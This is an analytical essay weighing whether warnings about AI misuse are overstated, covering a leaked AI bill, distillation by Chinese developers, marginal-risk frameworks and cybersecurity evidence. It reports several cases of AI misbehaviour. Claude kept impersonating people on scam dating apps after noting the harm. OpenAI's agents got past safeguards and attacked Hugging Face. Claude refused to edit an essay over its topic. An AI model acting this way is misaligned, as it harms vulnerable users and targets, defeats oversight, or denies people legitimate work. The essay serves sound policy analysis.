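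The quarrel started on Sacks's podcast in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes what followed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms whose revenue or training spending falls below a certain level. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power. Sacks replied that models would wait in long queues for approval while China kept building without such limits. He wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", whereas he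 and his allies thought it too powerful to centralise.

Sacks's two objections are in tension. Queues for approval would delay the most advanced models first, and those belong to the companies that are supposedly capturing the regulator. Both objections can hold only if these companies would lose ground to China but gain more at home. That is possible, but it depends on the size of each effect, and Sacks offered no estimate of either.

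Kahn answered that most regulated industries still have plenty of competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Restaurants are an imperfect comparison for AI companies, because they don't need billions of dollars of chips to open. The AI industry is also already concentrated, so it has fewer small firms to lose, and losing each one may matter more.

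### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gave the same thresholds.

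Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

The angriest critics were people who want strict regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed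 out that it would require a court to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a model, because it was written to stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Only Congress could tighten the rules, since the Commerce Department could never set standards of its own.

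Hashim did like parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and containment failures, which he thought were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft bill did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, that the company would revise the language on state laws, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He added that the thresholds came straight from California law, though it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy closely, quotes most of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is not persuaded by it. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, since some of the possible mistakes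 are irreversible.

The defence based on California law is weaker than it sounds. SB 53 uses those figures to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit the government, which would have to prove that such a catastrophe was imminent before it could act. Most misuse would never qualify. A gang that used AI to steal $50,000 from each of 10,000 people would have taken $500 million, half of the required damage, and fraud is not on the list of causes. Of the seven kinds of activity in Anthropic's September threat report, the blocking power would cover only two, cyber operations and biological misuse.

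The draft is good evidence of self-interest, but not the kind that Sacks and LeCun allege. If competition among auditors lowers the price of audits, the audits will not ruin small competitors. The draft would mainly protect the leading developers, including Anthropic's rivals, from the federal and state governments. Hashim reads it as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. This fits Stigler's account of industries shaping their own regulation. But a company that exaggerated dangers to win harsh laws would be unlikely to draft a mild one, unless it wanted credit for demanding regulation more than it wanted the regulation.

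### Distillation as misuse

Most of the cases in Anthropic's September report have victims outside the company, such as Ukrainian officials or lonely users of fake dating apps. But the first victim of distillation is Anthropic. The company accused seven Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers without permission, and gave figures for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
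|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they do not show which campaign was more intense. DeepSeek's campaign averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's rate. According to Anthropic, the other two developers acquired conversations indirectly, SenseTime by buying transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax by setting up a reselling service through a shell company.

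Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to covert, large-scale copying without authorisation. It considers this misuse for several reasons. The copying typically relied on fraud, using stolen credit cards, stolen login keys and thousands of fake accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded their own customers' requests and sensitive data to Claude. One DeepSeek user exposed working passwords for a Russian government database this way. These practices wronged people other than Anthropic, so they matter even to a reader who dislikes the company.

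The public safety argument against distillation is that a copied model gains Claude's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it published no measurements with this claim. The best supporting case is Zhipu, whose researchers set hacking challenges for leading American models before the release of GLM-5.3 and collected the solutions. They tried Anthropic's Fable first, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best one. Even in this case, people outside the industry are harmed only if someone uses the finished model for a crime they couldn't have committed with another model. Hacking skill also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu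 model with open weights, to investigate OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic would want to stop distillation even if the copies were harmless, because it lets competitors reproduce expensive work at a fraction of the cost. Its decision to list the practice beside weapons and fraud is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous the practice is. "Commercial copying, often by fraud, with a possible security risk" would be a fairer description than "misuse". Mishcon de Reya add that an industry facing lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books needs to explain its complaint more fully than it has.

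The US government made accusations as well. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology, and China rejected the claim, as The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported. In September, just before Anthropic's report came out, several American agencies issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The government thus endorsed the warning that best protected American companies' revenue, shortly before the president dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax.

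China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies on September 9. It called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said Washington wanted to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) also reported the threat. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the American reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

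The accused companies have said less. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

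The ministry has a point about double standards, and it is right that distillation is ordinary, as Anthropic concedes. But none of these replies addresses the fake accounts or the stolen cards, which separate the alleged campaigns from ordinary practice. The ministry also made its statement a day before Anthropic published its detailed figures, so the statement cannot be a rebuttal of them.

### Danger as advertising

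A company may be believed more readily when it warns that its product is dangerously good at breaking into computers than when it boasts about the product, because people tend to trust admissions that seem to go against the speaker's interests. A bank choosing a tool to find flaws in its software would take "too dangerous to release" as a strong recommendation. The Stack quoted a critic of Anthropic's November 2025 report who complained that the company had spent the whole report showing how its AI could help intruders.

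LeCun dismissed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld because of its hacking abilities, as "BS from self-delusion". TelecomLive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that he was responding to Aisle, an AI security company, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of Mythos's analysis. This accusation differs from the one he made in 2025, because people who delude themselves believe what they say. Aisle's claim, if true, also weakens the warning much less as a warning than as an advertisement, because it would mean that Anthropic's model was less special than it seemed and that many more people could already find such security flaws.

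The advertising theory is also hard to reconcile with another complaint from the same critics. On Sacks's podcast, Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Warnings that turn people against a product are poor advertising for it. The two complaints can both be true if the warnings persuade big customers and investors that AI is powerful but persuade voters that it is dangerous. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's mood. He said the industry had lost people's trust and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win it back.

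Investors are the more important audience in 2026, with Anthropic's share sale approaching. Kahn's newsletter put the company's valuation at $965 billion in May. Citing Bloomberg, it put annualized revenue at $65 billion by August, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that the two companies had used the alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training its most advanced models.

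The timing of the warnings suggests self-interest but is hard to interpret. Anthropic published its three threat reports of 2025 well before any share listing was close. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to talk about danger, since American securities law requires it to disclose serious risks and investors can sue if it hides them. The alarm in September coincided with a fall in technology shares, which is bad for a company preparing to sell its own. In June, Amodei published his call for a power to block unsafe models one day after the release of Claude Fable 5, which looks like marketing. But on June 12 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, which the company presumably did not want.

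The threat report contains evidence for both readings. Some of its findings reflect well on the newest products. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved older or smaller models, and Zhipu's researchers gave up on Fable in favor of a competitor with weaker safeguards. But the report also includes findings that seem unlikely to persuade anyone to buy Claude. On a network of dating apps, Claude posed as thousands of people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Some users told it about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

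### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than what AI already does. She said in the Associated Press investigation that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, comes at the expense of "other safety-critical risks that exist today". She gave the example of military systems that already kill people. The article also listed data centres' effect on the environment, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking incidents as neglected subjects. LeCun made a similar argument in 2023, but the neglected harms he cited were data theft and the exploitation of workers.

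Shoker's argument does not support the view that misuse warnings are exaggerated. If she is right, the public hears too little about some kinds of misuse because executives prefer to talk about the end of the world. Surveillance is one of the harms she says get too little attention, and it is also one of the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report.

Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, goes further and argues that companies shift blame from the people who built a model to the model itself when they describe it as an independent agent that "went rogue". He thinks OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach emphasised the agents' autonomy at the expense of human failures such as flawed protocols, excessive ambition and unchecked competition. He thinks this language also gives the technology a useful mystique, and he traces it to the legal fiction that treats corporations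 as persons.

Ahmadzai is right that people made the decisions that mattered, including the decision to switch off the filters. But describing what the agents did does not excuse anyone, because a report that agents got past a safeguard also shows that the safeguard was too weak. OpenAI disclosed the missing filters itself, and anyone building a better sandbox needs to know what the agents did. The blame-shifting argument may work better for misuse, which Ahmadzai does not discuss. In a threat report, the wrongdoer is always someone other than the company or its model, and a reader focused on Russian spies may not ask why the safeguards failed to stop them.

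Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about AI's benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

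That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about what months of coverage might do, since participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. It also doesn't test Shoker's concern about what companies and governments prioritize. People can worry about many things at once, but a congressional committee has to choose which bill to take up, and a newspaper has to choose which stories go on the front page. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, the federal power to block a model would cover only catastrophes, while child safety and civil rights would stay with the states.

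## The view that misuse is real but its added risk is overstated

A person can accept every case in Anthropic's threat reports, trust the company's motives and still think the warnings are exaggerated. Criminals robbed strangers and broke into networks long before chatbots existed, and some of those who now use Claude would have done much the same damage without it. People who hold this view dispute how much harm AI adds and whether restricting AI models is a good way to reduce it.

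The main statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, though it may be as important as electricity or the internet, which they also count as normal technologies. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they think bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online.

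### Why a model cannot judge intent

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this defence will always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts that the model often lacks. Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker searches social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a persuasive message, and then uses the passwords that the victims give away. A marketing department might do all of this except the last step. Only the attacker's own software contains the plan that turns these tasks into a crime, and it can give the model one task at a time. A model that is asked only for a friendly email to an accountant can't distinguish an attacker from a marketer, so it can't refuse all such attackers without also refusing many honest users.

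A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would make the system less secure, because it would hold private data that it doesn't need and that someone could steal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for persuasive writing. It is weaker at the end of their own example, since asking a model to log in with a stranger's password is suspicious in itself. The argument is also about single requests, while a company that runs a closed model can look at thousands of them together. Anthropic could see 2.36 million flirtatious messages coming from a single network of dating apps, though any one of them would have proved nothing. A careful criminal can avoid this by spreading the work over several companies' models or by downloading an open-weight one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals hinder casual offenders.

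Refusals also hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its breach. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, gives a more minor example. Claude Fable 5 refused to edit the essay because of its topic and passed the job to a less capable model.

### Defences downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences "downstream", at the points where an attack reaches its target. The defences against phishing are email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Those against hacking are programmes that find and fix software flaws, and those against biological weapons are checks on people who try to buy dangerous materials or equipment.

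An email filter works the same way whether a person, Claude or a downloaded Chinese model wrote the message. The great advantage of such downstream defences is that they work without anyone having to control every model in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. Such a policy can fail all at once if one model leaks or training becomes much cheaper. Restrictions may also take tools away from defenders. Google has built language models into its fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs. If every developer made its models useless for finding flaws, Google would lose that help, while a determined attacker could train their own model.

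This argument is about where to put defences. It doesn't settle how much harm AI adds, and showing that the added risk is small would require measuring it. Someone could believe that AI has made phishing far worse and still think better filters are the best answer.

### Marginal risk in six steps

The usual measure of this added harm is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models. Narayanan was one of the 25 authors. Others worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in keeping such models legal, though the authors wrote that they did not speak for their employers. They asked how much open models increase the danger from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. Their method has six steps:

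1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the attack. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical, such as spam filters, and legal, such as laws against distributing images of child sexual abuse.
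4. Look for evidence of added risk, given those defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, while one that produces more abuse images than the police can investigate adds a lot.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

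Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found that six had left out at least part of this analysis. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger. The paper's general finding was that nobody had done enough research to know the marginal risk, so people who cite it against the warnings cannot use it to show that the risk is small.

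The authors then assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse. They rated it as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used fuzzers and similar tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the job with open models. They rated it as considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. A single bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older methods. But users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, beginners can then use the adapted model, and it may run on a phone.

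The sixth step has proved important to the first of these ratings. In February 2024, the authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding flaws. Anyone who quotes the low rating today has to show that both assumptions still hold.

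As its authors acknowledged, the framework doesn't weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 criminals attempt a certain fraud each year, and using AI raises their success rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The number of successful frauds then rises from 20 to 30. A newspaper could truthfully report 30 frauds committed with AI, although AI added only 10.

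Now suppose that AI also makes the fraud cheaper to attempt, so 1,500 people try it. At a success rate of 3 per cent, 45 of them succeed, which is 25 more than without AI.

| Situation | Attackers | Success rate | Successful frauds | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0 |
| AI improves each attacker's skill | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 10 |
| AI attracts more attackers | 1,500 | 2% | 30 | 10 |
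| AI does both | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 25 |

Each effect alone adds 10 frauds, but together they add 25. The extra five occur because the 500 new attackers also have the higher success rate.

An experiment that gives AI to some volunteers and not to others can measure a rise in success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, but not a rise in the number of attackers from 1,000 to 1,500, because the researchers decide how many people take part. If AI attracted new criminals without making any of them more skilled, such an experiment would find no effect, even though frauds had risen by half. Police records might show a rise from 20 frauds to 45, but not whether better criminals or more criminals had caused it, or whether AI had anything to do with it. Researchers therefore have to measure skill and the number of criminals separately to know how much AI adds.

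With 1,500 people trying, downstream defences at banks and email providers would have to cut the success rate from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent to bring the number of frauds back to 20. Defences that only cancelled the improvement in skill would still leave 30 frauds.

Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers attacks from phishing to state espionage. For each, the researchers estimated the risk if nobody gained anything from AI, and then the risk added if every attacker made full use of it. The second figure therefore describes a possible future rather than today's crime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the baseline figures come from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. In one check, the researchers gave an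 expert falsified estimates to see whether the expert would object, and the expert challenged three. The paper also notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because no AI system can escape control in a world without AI.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using such models to set limits. Companies would define unacceptable misuse by the amount of harm they expect AI to add, so that outsiders could compare limits across companies. Narayanan and Kapoor will probably be hard to convince, because in their 2025 essay they reject probability estimates for AI catastrophes on the grounds that there are no similar past events to base them on. That objection is persuasive for an attack with an AI-designed virus, but much less so for phishing or ransomware, where there are many past cases.

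### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson published *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, an essay about their work. According to their reply, he agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but did not agree that its dangers were normal. He thought AI had abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justified extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

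*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute later that month, separates two arguments that readers had run together. The first is that AI changes the economy slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Criminals have to do none of this, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. The second is that protection depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. The paper says that AI might upset this balance in cybersecurity, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are likely to be at real risk.

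They still opposed heavy restrictions, largely because of experience with earlier technology. The early internet allowed worms to cause billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds to knock major shopping sites offline. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The American government did try to restrict encryption, on the grounds that it would help criminals hide, but it later mostly gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption.

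On September 14, 2026, the day Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They blamed this on paying too little attention to "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than others. They said they had also been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions with their own agents. They now describe AI-enabled hacking as an urgent risk, and think that although nobody can yet be certain AI will favour attackers, there is enough evidence to act as if it might.

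They think other parts of their view have held up, including the prediction that dangers would appear gradually. For example, the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents became public while such agents were still bad at concealing it and far from able to cause serious harm.

In their 2025 essay, they wrote that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, and concluded that restricting such searches would be counterproductive unless that changed. Seventeen months later, they thought it might be changing. A politician who cites the essay to show that AI hacking is under control is therefore citing a judgement they no longer hold.

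### A baseline that keeps rising

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The last two baselines rise with every release.

Suppose 20 frauds succeed with the help of one AI model, and each new model increases that number by 10 per cent over the model before it. Every developer could truthfully report that its model adds little, but after eight releases the number of successful frauds would have risen to about 43. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly stays in a pot because the water warms so slowly.

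The problem is worse for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns against approving each open release because it is only slightly riskier than the last, and calls this practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

This is a good objection to how some developers use marginal risk, but not to the idea itself. Kapoor and colleagues had allowed for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so their framework permits a comparison with a world without AI. The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer releasing an eleventh open model should ask how much danger it adds to the ten that criminals can already download, and the answer may be none. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals should ask how much danger all the models together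 have added. Most public warnings about misuse concern that total, so a finding that one new model is barely more dangerous than its predecessor doesn't refute them.

### Patches that arrive late

Downstream defences protect people only once somebody has installed them. Three security leaders interviewed in March 2026 for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations were unprepared. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, explains the delay with the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on the machine depends on something equally old. Meanwhile, an attacker with an AI system can test publicly known flaws on tens of thousands of targets without waiting for a committee's approval.

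Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument that September. He warned that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But Martin also notes that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was a point in favour of the sceptics, since a large new ability had so far produced no matching increase in harm.

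Later reports make it risky to rely on the calm of September, though they offer an analogy and a headline rather than a count of attacks. In late October the technology writer Azeem Azhar compared a recent hack involving PHP, a programming language behind many websites, to the first Covid outbreak in Wuhan. He told Krugman (2026), in *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*, that AI models had become good enough to find many flaws quickly and combine them in ways that human hackers would not. A few days later, Hindustan Times published *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in* (2026), whose headline also suggests why some people distrust the companies' warnings.

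Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that defences are slow. In the May essay, they argue that governments should pay to speed them up, for example by funding AI-assisted security tests for schools and hospitals, and rewards for finding flaws in more than just technology companies' products. They think restrictions on models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

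They also say governments have done so little because strengthening thousands of institutions requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order. This explanation is plausible, but it creates a problem for their position. If governments are bad at building downstream defences, the public has to rely on the defences that already exist, and AI adds more risk than it would in a well-run country. The fifth step of the 2024 framework is to assess how easily people could defend themselves, but an airport that could replace its old computer remains easy to attack until it does so.

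A delay of a few months may also be more useful than they suggest if hospitals use the time to install patches. They partly concede this, writing that voluntary testing before release, which the White House was then considering, could help by giving defenders more time to prepare.

### Agents and the search-engine comparison

Uplift studies usually take an internet search as their baseline. That suits a chatbot that answers questions, but an AI agent may also be able to carry out parts of a crime, which a search engine can't do. A fairer comparison for an agent would be hiring a skilled accomplice, who costs money and might betray the criminal.

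The worked example assumed that each criminal made one attempt, but agents allow each criminal to make many. Suppose each of the 1,000 criminals runs ten agents, and each agent makes one attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success. That makes 10,000 attempts and 100 successful frauds, five times as many as without AI. Someone who measured only the success rate would miss this increase and conclude that AI had made the criminals less effective, because each attempt is half as likely to work as it was without AI.

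In May, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that fuzzers and related tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone could download them, yet society adapted without extraordinary measures. Their example shows that superhuman ability at one task need not cause a disaster. But a fuzzer only finds flaws, and someone still has to turn a flaw into a break-in. OpenAI's agents did that step themselves when they attacked Hugging Face.

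By September Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted much of this for hacking, which they said has unique properties that let agents carry it out autonomously. They did not concede the same for every other danger, and argued that each needs its own defences. A biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. An agent might order synthetic DNA, but a supplier that screens orders can refuse to send it. Better screening is one of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to introduce now.

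## The view that the warnings are justified

Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best-known scientific review of the risks he and Narayanan think people overstate. Narayanan was a senior adviser, though the report does not necessarily represent either man's views. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, and more than 100 experts guided the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers, but the writers had the final say over the text.

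Bengio and colleagues reached these general findings on misuse:

| Kind of misuse | What they consider established | What they consider uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and sexual images | Serious cases are well documented | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content | How well it works outside the laboratory, where its use is not yet widespread |
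| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give relevant information, including expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the need for materials and equipment still stops people |

They are confident that the abilities exist and, in the first three cases, that people misuse them, but they are much less sure how much harm AI adds. By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rated the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong and described misuse incidents as numerous and growing rapidly.

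Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies. They describe an "evidence dilemma" instead: governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. (Bengio is blunter when he speaks for himself, as in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.)

People who think the warnings are justified would rather act before there is proof of mass harm. They argue that models can now do more of the work that harmful acts require, that some people want to commit such acts, that the worst results cannot be reversed, and that defences take longer to build than models take to improve. If all of this is true, waiting for proof would leave too little time to prevent the harm.

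### Capable models and willing users

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. The British government wanted the institute's findings to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months. It also concluded that some barriers that had limited risky biological and chemical research to trained specialists were eroding. The institute warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, since its tests leave out much of what determines real-world harm.

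Whether anyone wants to use these abilities for harm depends on the crime. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, have watched offenders on dark-web forums discuss which AI models are the least censored, so these offenders clearly intend to misuse them. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes fraud networks that use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a human scammer takes over.

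Europol, the European Union's police agency, is less clear about how far the use of AI agents has gone. Its assessment calls agents "a developing driver for crime" in one place, but elsewhere reports that criminals have already begun using agents that can run whole crimes with little human involvement. The assessment relies mainly on qualitative intelligence from investigations, so, like Anthropic's threat reports, it can't show how common a method is.

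Intent is harder to establish for mass killing. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. This is a good reason to doubt that terrorist groups will soon attempt complicated biological attacks. But chatbots are cheap and adaptable too, so the same preferences could lead terrorists to use AI for simpler attacks.

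David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that does not sell AI, thinks Anthropic's September threat report settled part of this question. He wrote in the organisation's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the debate "is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI". He is right about misuse in general, but the biological cases are more ambiguous because, as he describes them, they involved researchers whose work could have had good or bad uses.

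### Irreversible harm and slow defences

A bank can refund a fraud victim, but deaths from an epidemic are permanent, and a sexual image of a child may circulate for the rest of that child's life. Releasing a model's files is also irreversible. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the warning that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities have spread. The case for acting before there is proof is therefore strongest for biological weapons and open-weight releases. It is weaker for ordinary fraud, where a government can observe the losses, adjust its rules and compensate victims.

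Europol calls the difference in speed between criminals and the police a "velocity gap". Investigators often have to request evidence from several countries, and the company that held it may have deleted it by the time they ask. Europol wants longer data retention and better access to data, so it has its own interest in the argument, though it doesn't sell AI.

If a hospital takes two years to replace an insecure computer system, the institute's doubling time implies that the length of the tasks models can complete will double roughly three times in that period, from, say, one hour of an expert's work to eight. The trend may not hold, and a task that is eight times as long is not eight times as harmful. Still, the hospital would be installing a system chosen to resist much weaker attackers.

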